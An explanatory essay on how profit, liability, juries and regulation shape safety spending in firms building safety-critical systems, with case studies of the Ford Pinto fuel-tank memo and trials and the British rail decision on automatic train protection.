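# How commercial incentives shape safety decisions in firms that build safety-critical systems

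## How a firm comes to accept a level of risk

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, or do comparable harm. Examples include cars, airliners, refineries and nuclear reactors, and the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now face the same kind of safety decisions. Private firms build many of these systems for profit. No such system is free of danger, so someone has to decide the acceptable risk, meaning how much danger may remain when the system goes into use. Regulators sometimes set this level, but they often leave much of the judgement to the firm, which also has to consider its costs, deadlines, investors and rivals.

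A company can nearly always improve safety by spending more. The economist John Kay points out that there is no limit to what a company could spend on making refineries, aircraft or drugs safer, but that unlimited spending would make oil, flying and medicine prohibitively expensive. Every firm therefore stops spending on safety at some point, and economists have a simple account of where a profit-seeking firm stops and why it may stop too soon.

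### What a prevented death is worth

Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a safety measure with the money value of the harm it would prevent. For deaths, the usual unit is the value of a statistical life, which is the sum a society or firm will spend to prevent one expected death among many people who each face a small risk. Suppose 100,000 people each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard, and each would pay $100 to remove it. On average, one of them will die. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent that death, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. Hardly anyone would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death, so the figure only makes sense for small risks spread over many people.

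Economists estimate the figure in two ways. Some study behaviour, mainly the extra pay workers get for slightly more dangerous jobs. Others ask people in surveys what they would give up for a small reduction in risk. Neither method is very reliable. According to a UK government research report, the recommended British value is still based on a very small survey from the 1990s.

Official values also differ widely. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in its March 2026 update, gives $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses a much lower figure. Its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a death at work at £2,264,000, of which £1,694,000 is for the lost life itself and the rest is for things such as lost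 output and legal costs. Officials within one country also disagree about whether to value all lives equally. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission began to count the death of a minor at twice the adult value, or up to about $26 million. It returned to a single value in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The Commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who had seen "no sound rationale" for the doubling.

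### Where the firm stops and where society would

In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) explains the standard model with a small example. An accident would cause harm worth 100, and only the injurer can make it less likely. The injurer can take no care, moderate care or high care. The table below gives Shavell's numbers and adds a last column showing the total cost to a firm that expects to pay 40% of the harm.

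| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Total cost to a firm that pays 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 9.2 |

Moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5, so it is worth taking. High care costs another 3 but reduces expected harm by only 2 more. By this calculation, society does best with moderate care, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

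How much care the firm takes depends on its liability, the legal duty to pay for harm it has caused. With no liability it takes no care, because care costs money and brings the firm nothing. If it must pay for all the harm, its costs equal society's and it chooses moderate care. If it must pay for only 40%, its cheapest option is again to take no care, so partial liability does not guarantee any care.

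Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm. The best *x* for society minimises *x + p(x)h*, but a firm that pays a share *s* of the harm minimises *x + s·p(x)h*. Each total is smallest when the next dollar spent saves only a dollar. The firm counts only its own share of the harm it prevents, so it reaches that point at a lower level of spending.

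The same thing happens with a single large decision. Suppose a safety fix at a chemical plant near a town would cost the company $60 million and prevent ten expected deaths among the residents, valued at $10 million each. The fix is worth $100 million to society, but the company expects to pay for only 40% of the harm, or $40 million, so it declines. The other $60 million is an external cost, meaning harm to people other than the company and its customers that the company does not pay for. The fix would pay for itself for the company only if it expected to bear at least 60% of the harm.

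The conclusion that the fix is worthwhile for society depends on the value placed on a life. If that value is below $6 million per death, the fix is not worthwhile for society either. The American figure is well above $6 million, and the British figure is well below it.

British evidence suggests that employers bear much less than 40% of the cost of a workplace death. HSE estimates that a death costs £2,264,000, of which the employer bears £111,200, or about 5%. The victim and their family bear around £2 million, and the government bears most of the rest. Employers bear a larger share of the total cost of work injuries and new cases of work-related illness, about 19% in 2024/25. HSE puts that total at £24.6 billion, with £4.6 billion falling on employers, £14.5 billion on individuals and £5.4 billion on government. These figures somewhat understate what a death costs an employer, because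 HSE does not count customers lost after an accident, and firms with dangerous jobs may already pay for some of the risk in higher wages. Both costs would have to be very large to raise the employer's share from 5% to 40%.

### Harm larger than the firm

The share of the harm that a firm bears shrinks further when the possible harm exceeds what the firm can pay. Lawyers call people "judgment proof" when they cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person has no more to lose from the accident than from one that does $30,000 of harm.

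Suppose a firm is worth $50 billion and its product has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the firm can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is 1% of that, or $0.5 billion. It will turn down any precaution that costs more than $0.5 billion, although society should be willing to spend up to $5 billion to remove the risk. Better courts would not change this, because the firm cannot pay more than it is worth.

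Shavell illustrates two consequences with a nuclear power company, which may build a plant it ought not to build and then spend too little on making it safe. Insurance could cover losses beyond the firm's assets, but such a firm has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses that somebody else would otherwise have borne. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* examines conditions under which such injurers instead spend too much on care, and shows that this does not happen when precaution reduces only the size of the harm and not its probability.

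### Buyers, managers and deadlines

When the people harmed are the firm's own customers rather than outsiders, the market could in principle make the firm pay for the danger, as a court would, because a more dangerous product would sell for less. This requires buyers who can recognize the danger. In 2010 the US road safety regulator brought in NASA to examine the electronic throttle of the 2005 Toyota Camry, after complaints of cars that accelerated on their own. NASA found no evidence that the electronics were to blame. In *How Safe is Safe Enough?*, Chizek describes a later lawsuit in which an expert witness testified that his team had found the kind of software malfunction NASA had looked for. If two teams of specialists can study the same throttle and disagree, a car buyer has little chance of judging whether it is safe.

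Managers answer for results over a few years at most. A manager who cuts maintenance can record the saving immediately. Suppose the cut adds a 1% chance of disaster each year and the manager moves on after five years. There is then about a 95% chance that the cut causes no disaster during the manager's tenure. After the fatal explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the US Chemical Safety Board criticised senior executives for demanding cost reductions at the expense of safety. Kay argues that pressure from financial markets to raise earnings per share caused competition to lower standards.

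Delay is also expensive, and it widens the gap between the firm's interests and society's. Suppose the $60 million fix also holds up a launch by three months, and each month costs the firm $30 million in profit. The total cost to the firm is then $150 million. Much of the lost profit may go to a competitor, which is a loss to the firm but not to society. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this pressure on AI companies, where a developer that postpones a model for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. It also describes a similar pressure on governments that regard AI as a strategic contest.

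### What pushes the other way

Firms take far more precautions than this alone would lead them to take, partly to protect their reputations. A manufacturer loses sales when the public can trace an accident to it, whatever a court decides. But customers and journalists mostly judge a firm against its competitors, and Kay thinks the safest course for a company is to stay slightly above the standards of its peers. Concern for reputation then keeps firms close to the industry's usual level of precaution, whether that level is high or low.

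Lawsuits affect the model most directly because liability makes the firm pay for harm to others. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. *Safety–Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2020) gives a well-known test for negligence, the Hand rule, as *b < PL*. A firm is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (*b*) is smaller than the probability of the loss (*P*) times its size (*L*). The probability is easy to forget after an accident. In an example from Harvard's *legal theory* pages, a neighbour's house burns down at a cost of $10,000. A precaution that would have cost $9,999 now seems worthwhile, though the expected cost of the fire was only $100.

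Shavell shows that either strict liability or negligence can lead a firm to take the right level of care if courts calculate correctly. The two rules differ in their effect on how much of the dangerous activity the firm does. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so liability gives it no reason to do less blasting or build fewer reactors.

As Chizek explains, most American states have some form of strict product liability, but courts usually consider whether the product was reasonably safe, and most want evidence that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Complying with regulations helps a manufacturer's defense but seldom decides the case. A firm that showed reckless or conscious disregard for safety may also owe punitive damages, which a court orders as punishment on top of compensation for the victim's loss. The victim's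 lawyers can demand the design documents, including those that show who decided what.

Legal liability works only when somebody sues and the firm can pay. Bengio and colleagues doubt whether existing law is suited to general-purpose AI, where harm is hard to trace to one design choice and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the companies that build on the model and its users.

Regulators' main advantage over courts is that they can act before anyone is hurt. Wortman and colleagues describe the underlying problem as moral hazard, in which one party decides how much risk to take and another bears the harm if things go badly. A profit-maximising firm has no economic reason to add protection that doesn't increase its profit, and regulation exists to require that further protection on behalf of the firm's neighbours. Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability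 and Regulation*, concludes that society generally does best to use regulation and liability together.

Rae, Megone and colleagues (2015) argue in *The Ethics of Acceptable Safety* that engineers who build safety-critical systems must address the ethical problems that come up in judging risk, and that their contracts do not always match the limits of this responsibility. For example, an engineer hired to assess one component may notice a danger in another.

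### How people in five British industries decide

Actual decisions follow the model only loosely. Sujan, Habli and colleagues interviewed 21 people for *How can health care organisations make and justify decisions about risk reduction?* (2017). The interviewees came from aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals, and rail and road transport, and included a safety superintendent at an oil refinery, a railway signalling design manager and several regulators. The researchers sorted the transcripts by theme to look for lessons for hospitals.

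Most decisions begin with engineers estimating how many people might die and what each remedy would cost, to the nearest order of magnitude. They rely heavily on professional judgement and even gut feeling. If they see no large cost, they usually stop there. Often they can cite established good practice instead of doing detailed calculations. They reserve a full cost-benefit calculation mainly for cases where the risk is high, the remedy is expensive and the rough estimates haven't settled the question. Even then, they apply it more to equipment than to changes in how people work, because equipment is easier to price.

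Those who did calculate costs and benefits started from an official value of about £1 million per prevented death. Some organisations raised it out of caution, for ethical reasons or to protect their reputation. This fits poorly with the simple model, which predicts that firms will count less than the full harm. A process safety manager in petrochemicals said that when managers at a site believed in an improvement that failed the cost-benefit test, they would look for another way to justify it. Another participant from that industry described the calculation as a way to persuade board members to spend.

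Participants knew that the tool could mislead as well as persuade. The numbers for rare disasters are so uncertain that analysts could adjust their assumptions until they got the answer they wanted. Regulators tended to challenge the assumptions rather than the arithmetic. Outsiders can rarely challenge either, because firms prefer not to publish such trade-offs for fear of looking unethical.

Twenty-one volunteers with an interest in the subject cannot represent five industries, and people have some reason to describe their own safety decisions favorably. All of the volunteers also worked under British rules that require firms to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The interviews are good evidence of how safety staff reason when a regulator may ask to see their reasoning, but poor evidence of what a firm does without that scrutiny.

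### Three rules for deciding

A firm that wants a settled policy can choose among three rules. It can weigh costs against benefits in each case and stop adding precautions when the next one would cost more than it is worth. It can hold every product to a fixed maximum level of risk, however profitable or useful the product is. British regulators have long used a similar approach, and *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes a division of risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. Or the firm can refuse to trade safety against any other gain. Kay calls the claim that safety must always come first "empty rhetoric", though a national government and a large aluminium company have both tried to follow that principle.

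## The Ford Pinto: putting a price on burn deaths

The best-known case of a firm weighing safety against cost is the Ford Pinto, a small American car that went on sale in September 1970. Ford did write down a calculation comparing the cost of burn deaths with the cost of preventing them, but it concerned a different hazard from the one in the usual account. That account says Ford knew the fuel tank could burst when another car hit the Pinto from behind, worked out that paying for the burn deaths would cost less than an $11 repair, and left the car unchanged. The stronger evidence against the company comes from another document that few people remember.

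### A car for under $2,000

Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968, aiming for a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and sold for no more than $2,000. The company was in a hurry. Carmakers normally finished their engineering studies before they settled the styling, but the Pinto's styling came first, and the engineers had to fit the parts into it.

Ford put the Pinto's fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of "crush space", the bodywork that can crumple in a crash before the damage reaches something vital. The differential housing, a metal casing on the axle with a flange and a row of exposed bolts, sat just ahead of the tank. A hard enough blow from behind drove the tank onto the flange and bolts. According to *1978*, a history of the Pinto recall, Ford ran a standard Pinto backwards into a concrete wall at 21 miles per hour within months of the launch. The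 filler pipe came out of the tank, and more fuel leaked through a puncture.

Ford had reasons besides cost for putting the tank there. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), which draws heavily on research by the law professor Gary Schwartz, reports that the engineers apparently planned to put the tank above the axle until they had trouble with the hatchback version. Well over 90 percent of standard American cars also had the tank in the same place, according to Epstein's *Is Pinto a Criminal?*, an article about Ford's later criminal trial. The Pinto's chief engineer testified that the main aim was to keep the tank as far from the passengers as possible.

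A California appeals court later set out the changes Ford could have made, what they would have cost, and how hard a rear impact the tank would then have withstood.

| Change | Cost per car | Safe in a rear impact at |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger rear structure, smooth axle housing, better bumper, 8 more inches of crush space | $15.30 | 34 to 38 mph |
| The same, plus a shield between the tank and the axle housing | $17.65 | 40 to 45 mph |
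| Tank above the rear axle, with a protective barrier | $9.95 | 50 mph or more |

On these figures, the best protection was also the cheapest, and its main drawback was lost luggage space. But an appeal court has to read the evidence in favour of the side that won at trial, so the figures are the ones that suited the victims' lawyers. Schwartz was more cautious after reviewing the trial record. He thought some of the proposals, such as a rubber bladder inside the tank, relied on technology that no carmaker had yet put into production. He found one combination of a stronger bumper, a smooth axle housing and extra structural members that would have cost about $9 and clearly made the car safer to some extent. He thought it plausible that Ford had rejected it because of the cost.

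"Fuel System Integrity Program Financial Review", a report discussed at Ford's product review meeting in April 1971, recommended waiting until 1976 to fit protective "flak suits" or bladders, which would cost $4 to $8 a car. The delay would save the company $20.9 million. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) quotes an internal memo with the same recommendation from a later lawsuit over a Ford Mustang II. The memo estimated that the whole fuel-safety programme would reduce Ford's profit by $109 million between 1973 and 1976. The passages that the courts quoted discuss only Ford's own money and include no estimate of how many people the delay might kill.

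### The famous sum

Ford's famous cost-benefit calculation appeared in a 1973 memo on deaths from fuel leaks and fires after crashes. The magazine Mother Jones printed the arithmetic in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977).

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
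| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the change** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The cost is nearly three times the benefit, so the change fails the test. Most of the benefit depends on the value assigned to each death. The injuries and vehicles together account for $13.5 million, so the change breaks even only if the 180 deaths are valued at the remaining $124 million of the cost, or about $689,000 each.

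Redoing the sum today requires putting the costs in today's money. US consumer prices have risen a little more than sevenfold since 1973, so the $11 becomes about $80 and the total cost about $1 billion. At the US Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million per prevented death, preventing 180 deaths is worth almost $2.6 billion, so the change easily passes the cost-benefit test even if the burns are given no value. The break-even value per death is about $5 million in today's money. Britain's official figure is much lower, and the change would still fail the test at that figure unless the analyst also put a much higher value on the burns.

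This comparison is a little unfair to Ford. Americans were poorer in 1973, and poorer people will pay less to reduce a risk. Adjusted for inflation, output per person has since grown by a factor of roughly two and a half. If the value of a statistical life rises in proportion, it would have been about $800,000 in 1973 dollars. At that value, the benefits of the change would still exceed its cost, but only narrowly.

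Sources disagree about where Ford got the $200,000 figure. Viscusi writes that Ford took it from typical court awards for a death, which mainly replace lost income and which he thinks are a poor guide to what people would pay to avoid the risk. The trade publication WardsAuto, summarising Schwartz, describes it as the regulator's own figure. The source affects how one judges Ford, because using court awards would mean it priced deaths at roughly what they might cost it in court, while using the regulator's figure would mean it was answering a government agency in the agency's own terms.

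In the same year, the engineer Edward Ivey also valued a life at $200,000 in an analysis for General Motors (GM), and concluded that preventing every fuel-fed fire was worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that it was "really impossible to put a value on human life". Lawyers for burn victims later argued that GM could have removed the danger in one model by moving the tank, at a cost of $8.59 per car. That change would also fail Ivey's test unless a life were valued at about $780,000 or more.

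The number of deaths prevented was at least as uncertain as the value placed on each. When the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), first evaluated its fuel-system standard for passenger cars, it estimated that the standard prevented 400 deaths a year at a cost of about $8.50 a car. A later study found no effect on deaths. An analyst using the first estimate would have approved the standard even at Ford's value of $200,000 per death, but if the later study was right, there were no prevented deaths to value.

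### What the memo was about

Mother Jones printed the arithmetic under a heading that linked the figures to a "Static Rollover Test". Ford prepared the analysis because NHTSA was considering a rule on fuel leaks from cars that roll over. The $11 was the cost of a change to prevent those leaks and had nothing to do with rear impacts or the bolts behind the Pinto's axle. The 12.5 million vehicles were the cars and light trucks of the whole American market. By 1973 the Pinto had been on sale for more than two years. Schwartz concluded that the memo does not show Ford balancing lives against dollars when it designed the Pinto.

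The memo compares the cost of a regulation across the industry with the deaths it might prevent, as government agencies do when they write safety rules. It is not evidence that Ford compared its own legal bills with the price of a repair, as the legend claims. The analysis may still be biased, because Ford opposed the rule and had a reason to make it look expensive.

The mistake has lasted even among specialists. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* (2000), MacCoun still described Ford as having rejected an $11 change to each Pinto that could have prevented almost two hundred burn deaths.

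### Five hundred deaths or twenty-seven

The legend began with Mark Dowie's article "Pinto Madness" in the September/October 1977 issue of Mother Jones. Dowie estimated that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people, and perhaps as many as 900, who would otherwise have escaped serious injury. Schwartz preferred the count from NHTSA's investigation, which found 27 deaths in Pinto fires after rear-end collisions. The agency may have missed some cases, but these are unlikely to explain the gap between 27 and 500.

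The Pinto also compares better with other cars than its reputation suggests. One set of figures in *Polishing up the Pinto* gives it 7.0 fatal accidents with fire each year per million cars, against 7.3 for all small cars and 6.8 for all vehicles. Its overall death rate was below the subcompact average in both 1975 and 1976. The exception was fires after rear impacts, where the Pinto's death rate was 2.74, about 22 percent higher than the 2.24 for other small cars. Schwartz warned against reading much into that gap, partly because the comparison included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had its engine, not its fuel tank, at the back. The government database also records only that someone died in a crash with a fire, not whether the burns or the impact killed them.

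The Pinto probably had a worse tank than most of its rivals, but it was not uniquely dangerous. In 1973 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety drove a Datsun into the back of a Pinto at 38.5 miles per hour. The Pinto's differential housing tore the tank, which leaked more than a quart of fuel a minute. In another test, a shock absorber bracket pierced the tank of a Chevrolet Vega hit at 39.8 miles per hour. In June 1978, after NHTSA concluded that the Pinto's tank was defective, Ford agreed to recall about 1.4 million cars and fit a longer filler pipe and a plastic shield to protect the tank from bolts.

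Ford could have acted several years earlier. Dennis Gioia coordinated its recalls in the early 1970s and later became a management professor. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992), he wrote that he was handling many possible recalls at once when the early reports of burned Pintos came in. He had learned to look for faults that turned up often or had an obvious cause, such as a part that broke in normal use. A handful of cars that burned after other cars hit them did not fit that pattern. He and his colleagues voted against a recall, and he went on driving a Pinto himself. By his account, he saw the reports as a weak case for a recall, never as a moral question or a question about what a life was worth. This is one man's memory, written many years later, but he was explaining his own failure and had little to gain by it. It suggests that the recall office went wrong by following a routine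 that did not require anyone to estimate how many people would burn.

### Two trials

In 1972 Lilly Gray's Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another Ford hit it from behind. Gray died of her burns. Her thirteen-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe and disfiguring injuries. In February 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and Gray's family about $600,000, and added $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million.

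Much of the trial in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* concerned how fast the other car had been travelling. Ford maintained that it was going more than 50 miles per hour, a speed at which even the victims' lawyers did not expect a good fuel system to hold. The jury evidently did not accept this. On appeal, Ford argued that punitive damages required malice and that it had never meant to hurt anyone. In 1981 the court held that malice includes a conscious disregard of the probability of injuring others. Ford's managers had crash-test results showing the danger and knew of cheap fixes. The court considered the 1971 financial review highly relevant, because a jury could reasonably infer from the evidence that Ford had put off the fixes to save money.

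The court also held that $3.5 million was not excessive. The award was clearly small relative to Ford's 1976 profit of $983 million, at a little over one day's earnings, and was about a sixth of the $20.9 million that Ford had expected to save by waiting. By itself, such an award would hardly have changed Ford's decision to wait. But the Pinto led to more than a hundred lawsuits, and Ford could not have been sure that the next judge would cut a $125 million award.

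The criminal case arose from a crash in Indiana in August 1978, when a speeding van hit a 1973 Pinto from behind and three young women died. The local prosecutor charged Ford with reckless homicide, which carried a maximum penalty of a $30,000 fine. After a trial of about two months, the jury acquitted the company in 1980. A hospital orderly had testified that one of the women told him before she died that they had stopped on the highway to retrieve a fuel cap. If so, the difference in speed between the vehicles was probably greater than the fifteen miles per hour the prosecution claimed. The judge had also excluded Ford's test results on earlier Pintos from evidence. The acquittal is therefore weak evidence that the jury approved of the car's design.

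Epstein thought the criminal case should never have come to trial. Civil courts already expected manufacturers to weigh the benefits of precautions against their costs, so a prosecutor could not treat the same weighing as proof of recklessness. In Epstein's view, a conviction required evidence that Ford's own officials believed the car was unreasonably dangerous and sold it anyway. California law was conflicting on this point. Two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury, the state's supreme court had issued a decision that, in Schwartz's reading, encouraged manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits.

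### Would jurors punish a good calculation?

Viscusi agrees that Ford's value of $200,000 per life was far too low, but he suspects that jurors would have punished the company for a sound analysis too. To test this, he gave almost 500 jury-eligible people an account of a car accident (Viscusi 2000, *Corporate Risk Analysis*). The versions differed in whether the manufacturer had carried out a risk analysis and, if so, what kind. In some, the company had used a higher value of life, as government agencies do.

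Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had analysed the trade-off. A careful analysis did not protect the company, and a higher value of life led to a larger award. Viscusi attributes the larger awards to anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen when choosing their own. A company that valued a life at several million dollars had given jurors a starting point of that size. A company that took deaths more seriously could therefore expect a heavier punishment than one that used a value as low as Ford's.

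The preference for punishing seems fairly robust. In a follow-up, Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, though the size of the award depended on how the analysis was presented. In a second experiment, participants would not or could not follow model instructions for setting awards. People who read a short description do not hear opposing lawyers or argue with other jurors, but deliberation may not help much. *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson's review of a book of some twenty experiments on punitive damages, reports that awards became larger and more variable when people decided as juries.

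The reason for the effect is less clear. Viscusi suggests that jurors who know how things turned out compare a dead child with a part costing a few cents or dollars, and forget the millions of cars in which the part would have made no difference. MacCoun accepts the finding but doubts that explanation. Everyone in the experiment knew about the accident, so knowledge of the outcome cannot by itself explain why they treated the company more harshly in some versions of the case than in others. The versions differed in the company's reason for not spending the money. Jurors may think it is worse for a company to leave a danger in place after working out what it will do to people.

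MacCoun's reading seems at least as plausible, and it fits the law better than Viscusi acknowledges. Punitive damages in the Grimshaw case depended on conscious disregard, and a written risk analysis is about the best proof that a company knew of the risk. Still, it is odd to treat a company that analyzed a risk more harshly than one that deliberately avoided analyzing it.

Real juries have reacted similarly. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered GM to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. The victims' lawyers had emphasized Ivey's $2.20 figure. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror told reporters. The court later reduced the punitive award to about $1 billion.

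### The incentive not to calculate

A company that expects this treatment has to worry about any written analysis that comes out against a safety measure, because a jury may one day see it. An analysis that favours a measure does no harm, since the company adopts the measure. The company can protect itself by adopting every measure it analyses, which would make its products safer than cost-benefit analysis recommends, or by not doing the analysis. It can also do the analysis without writing it down, in which case nobody outside the company can check it.

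Viscusi believes that American carmakers have largely given up systematic analysis, and offers GM as the main example. An internal GM memo told staff to avoid "judgment words" in reports, including "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "deathtrap" and "you're toast". During those years GM was selling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position, cutting the power and disabling the airbags. The company classed this as a customer convenience issue. By 2007 it had estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but it did not begin one until 2014.

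On the evidence now public, a proper calculation would have favoured the recall. GM acknowledged thirteen deaths. At $9.1 million each, the official value when Viscusi wrote, those deaths alone come to $118 million. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had approved fifty death claims, which would raise the total to $455 million. GM could not have known these totals in 2007, so this calculation relies on hindsight. An honest estimate at the time might have been lower, but there is no public sign that GM made one.

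Viscusi calls it a reasonable hypothesis that fear of juries caused this silence, but admits that nobody has established the link. At least some of the forbidden words have a simpler explanation. American law requires a carmaker to notify NHTSA within five days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect, and a company that never writes "defect" can put off making that determination. GM would have had this reason to watch its language even if no jury had ever seen a cost-benefit analysis.

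Viscusi has also argued for abolishing punitive damages against companies in safety and environmental cases. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (Viscusi, 1998) compared the four states that did not allow punitive damages with the rest of the country and found no sign that the four were less safe. They had 10.1 toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people between 1988 and 1992, compared with 10.8 in states where companies could not insure against punitive damages, a difference that was not statistically significant. The oil company Exxon helped to fund the research. The comparison is also weak evidence about cars, because a chemical plant operates under the law of one state, while a carmaker sells the same model in all fifty and will design it with the harshest juries in mind.

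His more modest proposal is to give firms legal protection for risk analyses that value lives at least as highly as the government does. An analysis using Ford's figure of $200,000 per life would not have qualified. Even with a higher figure, the number of lives that a change to the fuel system would save, whether 180, 400 or none, would have remained unsettled.

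## British railways: safety spending up to a published limit

In 1994 British Rail, then the state railway, calculated that a new safety system, automatic train protection (ATP), would cost far more than the official value of the lives it saved. ATP supervises a train continuously and brakes it if the driver goes too fast for the track or the signals. The government put copies of British Rail's report in the House of Commons library, whereas Ford's memo became a scandal once a magazine had printed it. Under British law, employers must weigh risk against cost and continue spending on safety beyond the point where the costs exceed the benefits.

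### A rule from a coal mine

The legal test comes from a court case over a miner's death. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground road secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to prevent the failure. In 1949 the Court of Appeal ruled that this meant weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may leave the precaution out only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

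The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 uses the same phrase for employers' general duties. HSE, the workplace safety regulator, usually describes this as a duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Its guide for new staff, *ALARP "at a glance"*, gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. HSE has no formula for the cases in between. It believes that when the risk is larger, costs can exceed benefits by a larger factor before they count as grossly disproportionate. It does not accept a firm's inability to afford a measure as a reason for not taking it.

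This is stricter than the American Hand rule, under which a firm is careless only if the precaution costs less than the expected harm. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff gives an example in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*. A factory has 1,000 workers operating a type of machine that kills one in 10,000 of its operators each year, so it should expect one death every ten years. A modification would halve the risk for the ten years the machines have left, saving half a life. If a life is valued at £1 million, ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending up to £500,000 on the modification. Under the Edwards test the factory might have to pay £1 million or more, depending on what a court would call gross. Wolff notes elsewhere that people still dispute whether the extra margin applies at all.

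Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, argues that the margin made sense in 1949 but no longer does. The court had no official value for preventing a death, only compensation payments, and the miner's widow had received £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 prices. If the judges had that benefit in mind, it was reasonable to demand spending far above it. The official value in 2009 was £1.59 million, about 60 times as much, yet the wording of the test has not changed. The rail regulator replied that Parliament would have written a different test into the 1974 Act if it had wanted one. Evans is guessing what the judges had in mind, but the test does cause a practical problem, because a manager who does not know what counts as gross, and does not want to break the law, will tend to overspend.

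The test does not apply in the same way at every level of risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, sets out three bands:

| Band | Yearly risk of death to one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
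| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in construction, a dangerous trade, about 1 in 21,000 workers were killed in 1999/2000, which is below the limit. The limits are also little help in judging a railway, where the average passenger's risk is low but a single accident can kill dozens of people. HSE allows for this by treating public reaction to a disaster as a separate reason to act.

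### Clapham and the decision of 1995

In December 1988 a collision near Clapham Junction in south London killed 35 people. Faulty signal wiring caused it, and automatic train protection (ATP) would not have prevented it because ATP relies on the signals. The inquiry under Anthony Hidden nevertheless recommended ATP for the whole network (BBC News, 1999). British Rail already intended to fit it, and set up pilot schemes on the Great Western and Chiltern lines.

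The pilots worked, but ATP's price was much higher than Hidden had expected. On Evans's figures, ATP would have cost £482 million over 20 years, in present value, and saved £32 million in damage and disruption, for a net cost of £450 million. It would have prevented deaths and injuries worth £25 million at the official value of £784,000 per death, equivalent to about 32 deaths when injuries are counted as fractions of a death and later years are given less weight. Dividing £450 million by 32 gives about £14 million per death prevented, or 18 times the official value. British Rail's cash figures, as reported by StrategicRISK, were £750 million and about 50 lives, or about £15 million per life. Evans thinks in hindsight that the cost estimate was too low, which made ATP look better value, and that the 8% discount rate was too high, which made it look worse.

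The transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, rejected network-wide ATP in March 1995. His statement in Hansard (1995), Parliament's official record, said that accidents ATP could prevent accounted for about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides. The safety authorities had advised him that other safety measures would probably save more lives for the money. He kept the pilot schemes running and accepted advice that new high-speed lines should have ATP as standard.

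In July 1995 the opposition's Michael Meacher told the Commons that fitting ATP to the busiest 30% of the network would have covered 80% of passenger miles and could have saved "dozens of lives" in five years (Hansard, 1995). British Rail's estimate of 50 lives over 20 years implies only 12 or 13 in five years for the entire network. But he was right that ATP would have been better value on some lines than the national average. If 30% of the network had accounted for 30% of the cost and 80% of the benefit, the cost per death prevented would have fallen from £14 million to about £5 million. That is still well above the £2 million or so that the railway was then willing to pay, and the true figure would have been higher, because trains that use the busy lines also need the equipment.

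### The cheaper system

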